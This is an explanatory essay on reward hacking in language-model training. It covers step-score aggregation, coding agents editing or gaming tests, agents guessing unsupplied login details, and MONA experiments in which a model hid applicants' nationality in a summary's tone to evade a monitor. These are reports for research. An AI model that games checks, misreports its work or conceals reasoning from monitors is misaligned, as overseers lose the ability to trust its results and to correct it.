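*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of detailed scoring from the effect of a bad grader. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked an AI agent's action. Each case had ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved, and a program could work out exactly which features mattered. The researchers could therefore train the model on a perfect score for its reasons, or train it on a flawed score while tracking the perfect one.

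The model started with a true score of 0.731 on rules it had not trained on. Training on the perfect score raised this to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. A second, flawed score checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to determine the decision. When trained on this score, the model learned to cite almost everything, which always passes the check. In one run the flawed score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667.

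Rewarding only the right decision didn't help much either. The model already got nearly every decision right, so 137 of the 150 updates had no differences in reward to learn from, and the true score ended at 0.714.

Detailed scoring therefore helped when the scores were accurate and did harm when the grader was too generous about something the model could easily do. The size of the harm is less certain. When Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and models, the flawed score did harm in all ten runs, but by less than 0.1 each time, compared with about 0.2 originally. The perfect score also included a penalty for a wrong decision, so the experiment did not test process scores that were entirely separate from the result.

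*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model trained to write critiques like those people had written. When the reward measured only how many points from the human critiques the model covered, it wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

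Few developers can compute a perfect score, but they can give the grader more information about the problem. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2026) used a grader that judged the whole chain of reasoning against a rubric written for each problem. Training with this grader produced better results on four mathematics tests than training on answers alone. It also reduced by 71% the number of "miracle steps", in which a solution jumps to the right answer without justification.

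Such a rubric can require particular steps, so a sentence that only announces an attempt should get very little credit. The Qwen grader checked each line for errors but had no list of what a complete solution needed to contain.

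## How step scores are added up

Rewarding progress can go wrong even when every measurement of progress is accurate. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. At first they rewarded it for getting closer to the goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

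Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the program earns a point for each metre it gets closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 40 metres across brings the bicycle about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and back again during the other half, so each lap earns about 40 points. After 25 laps the program has earned as much as it would by reaching the goal, and it can keep circling.

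A policy that earns points for good steps can similarly write more steps than the problem needs. Whether the extra steps increase its reward depends on the aggregation, the rule that combines step scores into one reward.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Researchers use the term reward shaping for extra rewards that guide learning. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a trainer can add a bonus for each move without changing the best policy, as long as the bonus has this form:

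F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

- s is the state before the move, and s′ is the state after it.
- Φ is the potential, a number that the trainer assigns to each state. For the bicycle, it could be minus the distance to the goal in metres.
- γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward one move later is worth compared with the same reward now.

If γ is 1, the bonus is simply the change in potential. Moving from 1,000 metres away to 960 metres away earns 40 points, and moving back costs 40. The bonuses cancel around any loop. For a loop through states A, B and C, they add up to

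(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Around a loop, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero. On any other route, the potentials in the middle cancel, which leaves the final potential minus the starting one. With γ below 1, the discounted total after T moves is γ^T × Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the trainer sets the potential of every finished state to zero, all completed routes from the same start get the same total bonus, so the bonuses can't favour one route over another. They can still help the policy find a good route sooner.

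Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards, other than rescaling them all or adding bonuses that come from a potential, can make a worse policy score highest in some task. They traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential.

The theorem preserves the ranking of solutions set by whatever the trainer already rewards, such as right answers. If a trainer had no other reward and followed the theorem strictly, every solution would get the same total and the policy would have nothing to learn. Trainers who use step scores in place of answers want the scores to change which solution ranks best, so the theorem gives them no protection if the scores are wrong.

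### The same scores under different rules

The table compares four invented solutions. The flawed one has four steps, which score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. The padded one has eleven steps, which all score 0.9 except the third, which scores 0.2. The empty one is a single step that scores 0.95 and contains no mathematics. The sound one solves the problem in four steps that score 0.9 each.

| Rule | Flawed | Padded | Empty | Sound |
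|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.8 | 9.2 | 0.95 | 3.6 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| Changes in score, starting from 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

Summing the step scores strongly rewards padding, because every step with a positive score adds to the total. Taking the mean limits this effect, but extra steps still dilute the bad step and raise the reward from 0.7 to 0.84.

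When a solution's score is its lowest step score, padding doesn't help, because the 0.2 remains however many good steps are added. The Paris temperature was a daily maximum, so one false reading was enough to set it. To get a high minimum, a policy needs a high score on every step, much as a fixer may need several players to cooperate. But the policy also determines how many steps there are. If it writes one harmless sentence, it needs only one high score to beat the sound solution.

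Under the last rule, each step earns its score minus the previous step's score. The flawed solution earns 0.9, 0, −0.7 and 0.6, which add up to 0.8, its last score. Adding another step at 0.9 after a step at 0.9 earns nothing, so there is no reason to pad the solution. But the total now depends only on the last score. If that score estimates the chance of success, 0.8 may be fair, because the model has recovered from its mistake. If it only measures whether the last line is correct, one correct line can cancel the penalty for an earlier error. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the trainer has let the final potential vary.

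Adding a reward for right answers helps with some of these rules. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and only the sound solution gets the answer right. Under the minimum, the sound solution gets 1.9 and the empty one still gets 0.95. Under the sum, the sound solution gets 4.6, half the padded solution's 9.2. Raising the value of a right answer to 10 would fix this case, but a policy could then add more padding.

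### Limiting what steps can earn

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* reports an early example from 2024. The researchers trained small language models on mathematics, adding the step scores to a reward of 5 for a right answer. One model began to write steps of a single word or emoji. The grader gave some of these steps only 0.1 to 0.2 points each, but every step added to the sum, and one solution totaled about 146 points.

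Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step may not prevent this. If a filler step scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1, the step still adds 0.8 to the total. When the researchers tested this kind of penalty on artificially padded solutions, repetitive solutions could still score higher than the correct one. The same could happen when the reward was adjusted for length.

One of the two other remedies they tried, "Clip", subtracts a threshold from each step score and caps the result at zero. No step can earn a positive reward, so padding a solution can't raise its total. With a threshold of 0.8, the flawed and padded solutions would both get −0.6, all of it from the bad step.

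"Delta" also subtracts neighbouring scores, but in the opposite order from the rule in the table. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step earns nothing. The flawed solution's steps earn 0, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 0.9, the first step's score.

The rule behind that odd-looking total makes more sense one step at a time. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus the rewards that come after it. Under Delta, the second step therefore gets 0.9 and the third gets 0.2, which are their own scores. Good later steps don't raise the third step's credit. The last step's credit depends only on whether the answer is right.

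| Reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Right answers on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Plus differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Plus clipped and differenced scores | 31.4% |

The 11.2% is from early in training, because accuracy fell later. Clipping and differencing prevented this drop, but together they beat training on right answers alone by less than one percentage point. The combination helped on nearly every measure across six models, so the gain may be real. Still, the experiments give stronger evidence that unlimited step rewards are harmful than that limited ones are useful.

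### Credit under the minimum rule

Cheng and colleagues argue that summing scores also gives credit to the wrong steps. For the flawed solution, the credit works out like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the sum | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Credit under the minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Adding up the step scores gives the mistaken third step more credit than the better step after it, and gives the opening steps the most. The minimum rule gives the worst step and every step before it the same low score, and gives later steps no credit.

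In one training example, a policy wrote three planning steps and then a six-step solution that contained errors. The sum made the planning steps more likely and the incorrect solution steps less likely, while the minimum rule made all nine steps less likely, with the largest reduction at the first mistake. Policies trained with the sum learned to plan without solving anything. One answered a trigonometry problem with seven steps describing what to do but never calculated the result.

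The experiments used a close approximation to the minimum, a weighted average in which each score r gets a weight proportional to exp(−r/T), so low scores count most. With T = 0.1, as in the experiments, padding would raise the flawed solution's score only slightly, from 0.203 to 0.206.

Policies trained on summed scores collapsed after about 25 updates. By update 80, their average accuracy on five mathematics tests had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. This happened even when the researchers also rewarded right answers on a tenth of the problems.

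With the minimum rule, adding those right answers had a very different effect:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
| Minimum step score only | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Minimum step score, plus right answers on 10% of problems | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

The combination did best for all three models while using answers to about 800 problems instead of 8,000. For the model that averaged 53.3%, however, most of the five-point advantage over using right answers alone came from one test, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. Its average on the other four tests rose by only about 0.6 points. The other two models improved more evenly across the tests, which is better evidence that the combination works.

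The balance between the two rewards also matters. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores, one run collapsed at update 365. The policy had started writing long, repetitive solutions that the verifier marked correct, and training failed within about five updates.

### Why the minimum rule seemed to work and fail

Tiwari and colleagues also used a policy's lowest step score as its reward, and the policy ended up writing one sentence and no mathematics. The 49.3% in the table doesn't contradict this, because Cheng and colleagues recorded it before their policy failed in much the same way.

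The failure came sooner for Tiwari and colleagues than for Cheng and colleagues, within 100 updates instead of about 270. Tiwari and colleagues' policy could solve almost none of its problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues' main policy could already solve 72% of one set of MATH problems before training.

A policy gains more by giving up on hard problems than on easy ones. If the worst step in a genuine attempt at an easy problem usually scores 0.8, switching to an empty step that scores 0.95 gains 0.15. The same switch gains 0.75 on a hard problem where the worst step usually scores 0.2. The empty response should therefore spread faster on hard problems. The experiments also used different graders, policies and ways of crediting steps, so difficulty is probably only part of the explanation.

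### Rewards that depend on the number of steps

A policy can also exploit the way a trainer divides a solution into steps. *ScalePRM* tested a reward that gave 60% of the weight to a judge's verdict on the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps the judge marked correct. The policy learned to break simple operations into smaller pieces. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps at update 80 to 39 steps by update 270.

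The benefit of doing this can be tiny. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the reward by only about 0.01. But the training method compares the rewards of solutions to the same problem and divides the differences by how much those rewards vary. When every solution gets the same verdict, training can learn only from small differences in the share of correct steps, which the division magnifies.

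Another reward in the same study had the opposite effect. It divided each step's reward by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each and a single correct step earned 1. Both solutions total 1, but the method then subtracted an average from every step. If that average is 0.1, the ten-step solution ends up with 1 − 10 × 0.1 = 0, and the one-step solution with 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The policy learned to put its whole solution into one step.

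Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem when they subtracted an average once per step. Their grader treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. They fixed this by subtracting the average in a way that didn't depend on the number of steps.

The judge can also combine the step scores itself. In *ScalePRM*'s most successful complete comparison, the reward was only the final verdict of the judge that explained its scores. A policy trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests, versus 43.9% for one trained on correct answers.

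The explanations seem to have mattered more than the step marks. On three of the tests, the policy trained with a judge that gave only a verdict reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 34.0% when the judge marked steps without explaining its marks and 41.1% when it explained them. The judges were twice the size of the policy and had learned from the judgments of an even larger model, which may partly explain why they could compete with known answers.

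This reward also needed strict format rules. Without them, policies learned to end their responses with an unrelated problem that they could solve. The judge approved the extra solution and gave full marks, while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

### Mixing in verified answers

Combining step scores with a reward for right answers doesn't always improve on rewarding right answers alone. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to combine them. One mixed the mean step score with the reward for a right answer. Another used the grader only to find the first mistake in a wrong solution, then gave partial credit to the steps before it.

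| Reward | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 33.7% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Right answers plus mean step score | 31.8% | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Right answers plus credit before the first mistake | 35.4% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Adding the mean step score made all three policies worse on average across eight tests. A mean gives every step in a solution the same reward, so the policy gets no information about which steps earned it. Crediting only the steps before the first mistake avoids this. Most wrong solutions would still get some credit, since 88% of a sample of 3,000 began with at least one correct step.

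The correct beginning of a failed attempt can be useful. On eight of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a model failed in all 32 attempts but found the right answer when it continued from such a beginning. Part of this success may come from making many more attempts.

Even this reward led to step inflation at first, because splitting up work before the mistake increased the amount of text that earned credit. The researchers reduced the problem by withholding credit from the last part of the correct section, which they made as long as the question. That length worked well in their tests but has no obvious justification.

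### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

VeriGate, a method from Agrawal and colleagues, keeps rewards for answers separate from step scores. The policy writes several solutions to a problem. If some answers are right and some are wrong, only the answers determine the reward. The method uses step scores instead when all the answers are wrong, but not when all are right.

Rewarding only final answers gives the policy nothing to learn from when every attempt fails, which happens often. Eight independent attempts at a problem will all fail about 43% of the time if each has a 10% chance of success, and about 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance.

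When step scores are in use, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares this sum with the average for the same problem. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's averages across six tests, with and without the rule that turns step scores on only when all answers are wrong. Training on answers alone gave 24.8%.

| How step scores were combined | Step scores always used | Step scores used only when all answers were wrong |
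|---|---|---|
| Product | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of current and later scores, compared with the average | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Accuracy depended more on when step scores were used than on how they were combined. Restricting their use raised accuracy by almost 17 points with the product and by about six with the sum. With that restriction in place, the product and the sum differed by only about one point.

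The paper describes VeriGate's improvement over answers alone as about 20%, which seems to be the average of the relative gains on each test. One test, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%, accounts for much of that figure. In percentage points, the average gain was about 3.0 for the small policy and 1.6 for a policy with 7 billion parameters.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that a habit has no effect on VeriGate if it raises all the step totals for a problem by the same amount. This removes one route to reward hacking, but a new habit usually appears in only some of the solutions. Those solutions score above the average, so training can still make the habit more common.

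The restriction also means that the method relies on step scores for the hardest problems, where they are least reliable. The grader's scores matched the correctness of answers fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on a harder set called DAPO-MATH. Before training, the small policy got every sampled answer wrong on 46% of the MATH problems and 83% of the DAPO-MATH problems. A method that uses step scores as a fallback would therefore use them on most problems in a difficult enough set.

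### Nine policies compared, September 2026

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* compared several graders under a restriction like VeriGate's, giving each step its own score without adding the scores of later steps. The policy, problems and aggregation were the same for every grader, so differences in the results should mostly reflect the graders.

Their own grader, RSP, scores the state of the argument after each step. It estimates α, the chance that the step breaks a valid argument, and β, the chance that the step repairs a broken one. If p is the probability that the argument was valid before the step, the new probability is

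p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

Suppose an argument has a 90% chance of being valid, and the next step is probably a mistake, with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1. The score falls to 0.19. A harmless filler step with α and β both at 0.02 then leaves the score at about 0.20, though a grader that looked only at the filler step might give it 0.9. A real correction, with β = 0.9, would raise the score to about 0.92. An empty opening could still score well, because RSP treats the argument as valid before the first step.

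The researchers trained RSP on both human step labels and final outcomes. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Answers only | 63.0% |
| With RSP | 65.4% |
| With Qwen's process reward model | 63.3% |
| With a grader trained on step labels and final outcomes, without RSP's links between steps | 63.1% |
| With a grader trained on outcomes only | 62.9% |
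| With a grader that also learned from its own confident guesses | 61.8% |
| With a grader that models the first error, trained on steps and outcomes | 61.1% |
| With a grader trained on step labels only | 59.0% |

RSP was the only grader that did clearly better than answers alone. Two others were slightly better and four were worse, including one that left the policy slightly less accurate than before training. Limiting when step scores apply therefore doesn't make a poor grader harmless.

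RSP's own advantage comes almost entirely from AIME, where it reached 38.9%, versus 23.3% for answers alone. On the other five tests, the two policies averaged 70.7% and 70.9%. This pattern would make sense if step scores help mainly on problems that the policy otherwise never solves. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain might be smaller on a larger set of hard problems.

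## When the outcome check is corrupted

In the mathematics experiments, counting right answers exposed policies that had learned to exploit their step scores. This worked because a model that only writes text can't change the answer key. A coding agent, which is a language model that edits files and runs programs to complete a software task, can sometimes change the check itself.

Software developers check code with tests, each of which runs the code on one input and compares the output with an expected value. "All tests pass" describes a handful of narrow events, though it sounds like an overall outcome. A function that gives the wrong output for 5% of inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60% of the time, without any cheating.

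Requiring every test to pass works like the minimum rule for step scores, because one failure is enough to reject a solution. But if the agent can edit the test file, a single change can make all the tests pass.

Developers who use outcome supervision for code usually score the code with tests, so the fair comparison is between step scores and those tests. If we said instead that a gamed outcome was never a real outcome, no evidence could count against the claim that narrow events are easier to corrupt.

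### How often coding agents game their tests

Ordinary benchmarks make it hard to tell whether an agent solved a task or cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this problem with tasks that no honest agent could pass. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written task, for example by altering one expected value, and told agents to follow the written task. Any pass therefore meant the agent had broken its instructions.

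OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered value from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

GPT-5's cheating rate also depended heavily on its instructions. The table covers tasks where two tests contradicted each other.

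| Change | Type of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | Software projects | 66% | 54% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | Software projects | 54% | 9% |

The looser instructions told agents not to modify the tests but didn't explain what to do if a test was wrong. Some agents may have treated the tests as a better guide to what the user wanted. The strict instructions told agents to stop and point out the faulty test, so that excuse is weaker there, but GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the larger tasks.

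Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents see which tests had failed and try again raised the average pass rate across models on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83%, but also raised the average cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

Later models still cheat on impossible tasks, but less often. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of one of Anthropic's system cards, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt that discouraged hacking lowered the rate to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

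Such rates overstate how often agents cheat in normal use, because an agent that can solve a task has less need to cheat. But cheating is also common on long tasks that are difficult but solvable. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a repost of findings by the research group METR, reports cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take people eight hours or more.

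In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR was estimating how long a task can be, in human working time, before the model fails half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. Even so, the 24-fold difference means that the test result was little evidence of the model's ability until somebody checked how the model passed.

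### Catching it

An obvious safeguard is another set of tests that the agent never sees. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking by comparing results on visible and hidden tests, in projects of up to 110,000 lines of code.

Hidden tests may not add much if somebody is already reading the work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model judge was very good at spotting clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

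Judges miss more cheating in larger projects. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models caught 86–89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on software projects. A reader can therefore make up for a weak outcome check, but less reliably as the work gets longer and harder to follow.

### Cheating that earns a reward in training

If an agent cheats during training and gets a reward, the next update makes the cheating more likely, whereas cheating after training spoils one piece of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model. During training on a large family of coding tasks, the model earned a reward by getting answers or tests from outside the task's own materials in about 0.06% of episodes. The rates for earlier Claude models ranged from 0.12% to 0.44%.

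Attempts were far more common. On tasks that the new model shared with other recent ones, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with the new model at the low end. Whether an attempt is bad often depends on context, so the rate of rewarded cases is more useful. It stayed roughly stable during training, which suggests that the rewards didn't make this kind of cheating more common.

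Anthropic had less success with tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of these tasks rewarded the model for guessing login details that nobody had given it, and the model also guessed them in tasks that didn't reward it for doing so. An audit found that about half of the computer-use environments encouraged hacking or were vulnerable to it. Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training.

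Anthropic had looked for loopholes before using these environments, but it had tested them with older models that weren't capable enough to find some of the hacks. A check that seems secure against one model may therefore fail against a more capable one.

### Hacks that take more than one step

A reader can often catch an agent that alters a test, because the act looks wrong by itself, but a plan made of innocent-looking steps is harder to catch. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) calls a plan multi-step reward hacking if it needs at least two steps to get the high reward and no single step would be enough. Majeed's scheme at Lord's was similar, because the no-balls were worth little until he used them to persuade a customer to pay for larger fixes.

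Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it credits each step with the rewards that come later:

credit for step i = r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} + …

Here r_i is the reward for step i, and γ is the discount factor. MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, A_i:

credit for step i = r_i + A_i

The overseer, a person or a model, estimates how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can base this estimate on anything it expects to happen, but not on what actually happens after the agent takes the step. The agent can still learn to carry out a long plan, as long as the overseer can see why each step helps.

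Suppose a model has to write tests for a program and then write the program. A grader checks whether the tests are correct but not whether they are thorough, and those tests then determine the program's score. The program scores below are invented.

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score for the program | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training (γ = 1) | 0.8 | 1.1 |
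| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training makes the model more likely to write trivial tests because they raise the program's score. Under MONA, trivial and thorough tests earn the same credit. This removes the model's incentive to stop writing thorough tests, though it doesn't teach the model to write them.

### Writing both the tests and the code

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on simple programming problems. The model wrote ten tests for each problem. Another copy of Gemini graded the tests for validity and correctness, and this score counted a tenth as much as the score for the code. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

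After about 500 updates, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times, then code that passed the test without solving the problem. On a list-sorting task that the MONA model solved correctly, this model's test used a list that was already in order, so code that returned the list unchanged got full marks.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward but produced code that did worse on good tests the researchers had held out. Someone who compared only the training rewards would have chosen the method that produced worse code.

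Signs of trouble appeared before the reward curves clearly showed it. In one problem, the code had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a text. After 300 to 400 updates, the model with ordinary training was testing only single words and an empty text, while the MONA model also tested whole sentences.

### Hiding nationality in a loan summary

In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of the applicant's nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

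A correct decision earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1. A model that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1.

The MONA model scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, although its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary described the same finances less favourably.

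To confirm that the decisions depended on nationality, the researchers switched the nationalities in the applications without changing the correct answers. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still hid it in the tone. They suspect that Gemini was already unlikely to mention nationality, so training arrived at a hidden way to convey it before an open one. A developer could therefore get concealed reasoning without penalising open reasoning.

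The trick also became more elaborate during training. Early on, the slanted summaries worked almost as well on an untrained copy of Gemini, which presumably responded to the negative tone as any reader might. Later, the writing and reading steps had started to work together, and the trained model could extract more from its own summaries than the untrained copy could.

### Blocking a camera

The third experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The researchers wanted it to push in only one box, so a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes if it first pushed one in front of the camera to block the view. Like the overheated thermometer in Paris, the blocked camera gave a false record of what had happened.

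*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the data the DeepMind team released for its neural-network agents. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of games, and did what the researchers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never exploited the camera and did what they intended in 99.9% of games.

MONA could also undo the hack. When Farquhar and colleagues used MONA to train an agent that already always blocked the camera, the agent learned the intended behaviour in about as many updates as an untrained agent needed.

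The experiments also included methods between MONA and ordinary training, which gave the agent credit for a limited number of later moves. Hacking became more common as this number grew. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the agent learned to do it only when it got credit for more later moves.

In the main version of this experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, so MONA had a nearly perfect overseer. The researchers also designed all three settings so that multi-step hacking would pay. The results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent such hacking, but they don't show how often it would arise in ordinary training.

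### Approving a step and scoring it

A grader that scores a step often judges only what is already written, such as whether a line contains an error, while an overseer who approves a step judges whether it will help with what comes next. The Qwen grader gave full marks to a sentence that only announced a solution. An overseer judging how much closer that sentence brings the solution should give it almost no credit.

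MONA did better than ordinary training in the two language-model experiments because a later reward could no longer make a bad opening step worthwhile. The scores for that step were crude in both experiments. One didn't measure whether the tests were thorough, and the other checked only for mentions of nationality. Ordinary training used the same scores and still produced hacks, so a better question doesn't fully explain MONA's success.

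This also explains why the results don't contradict the failures in mathematics. The Qwen policy's empty sentence earned its high score immediately, without any setup. If that grader had been the overseer in MONA, the policy would presumably have learned the same sentence. MONA guards against plans that exploit later rewards, but it needs an overseer who isn't easily fooled by the current step.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that adding a step score to an outcome reward, unlike MONA, teaches an agent to follow a process that looks good and also gets a high final reward. The loan model did this when it wrote summaries that satisfied the monitor but still conveyed the applicant's nationality.

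### When approval depends on results

A developer might want to base approval on outcomes, since an overseer's prediction can be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment by giving each summary to a fixed model that made the decision, then using the result as the approval for the summary. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model would make the "correct" decision, and nationality affected the decisions again.

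*Math-Shepherd*'s automatic step scores have the same weakness. They come from final answers, so a step that improves the result in an unwanted way still scores well. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such scores as a source of approval, so developers who follow this rule lose one of the cheapest ways to score steps.

Better forecasts can also cause problems. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in the summary and correctly predict a high reward, without mentioning that the agent had cheated. The overseer would then approve the summary because the forecast was accurate. It is safer to judge a step by whether the overseer understands why it should help.

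### What MONA gives up

An agent can't earn approval for a plan the overseer doesn't understand, even an excellent one. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say MONA would have difficulty producing such a move. In Go this would be purely a disadvantage, because the rules define winning perfectly. But when a task's score is flawed, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or a hack.

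An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each possible step, the agent can choose the best step every time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. People can often recognise a good step that they wouldn't have thought of, so the agent's advantage could be large.

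The agent still has a reason to deceive the overseer about its current step. A chatbot can get a high rating for one reply by flattering the user, and MONA doesn't prevent this. In the programming experiment, the model could have taken a single step to write code that handled only the listed tests. Much of the test-gaming by coding agents may also happen within one step, but a long run can contain hundreds of actions, and someone would have to decide how many of them make up a step.

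Removing the incentive for a multi-step hack may not prevent one. The agent could stumble on the first step because that step earns approval for other reasons. It could also have picked up a tendency to plan ahead in earlier training, an objection Farquhar and colleagues credit to the researcher Richard Ngo.

The January 2025 MONA paper advised developers not to use the method yet, since people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. The rates of reward hacking that evaluators and developers reported in 2026 weaken the case for this advice, but they don't clearly refute it. Anthropic, for example, did find the faulty computer-use tasks by monitoring, though training on them had already begun.

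### Replacing the perfect overseer

Heath's main contribution was to test the camera task with an imperfect overseer. He trained two simple classifiers to predict whether a move belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the researchers intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The classifiers may have been too inaccurate to teach the agent anything.

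The training was also very short. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations had only one run. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to exploit the classifiers.

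## Choosing how finely to score an AI system's work

Coding agents have gamed checks on results, and small policies have gamed scores for steps, so a developer can't pick a safe reward just by deciding how finely to score the work. Economists have studied a similar choice, between paying workers for overall results and paying them for particular actions, and two of their findings help explain when finer scoring backfires.

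### When a total is enough

In *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (1987), Holmström and Milgrom asked how an employer should pay a worker who can see how the work is going and adjust. In their model, the best contract pays a set amount for each event of a given kind, such as a sale, regardless of when it happens. The worker can exploit more complicated rules by adjusting effort in response to the results so far.

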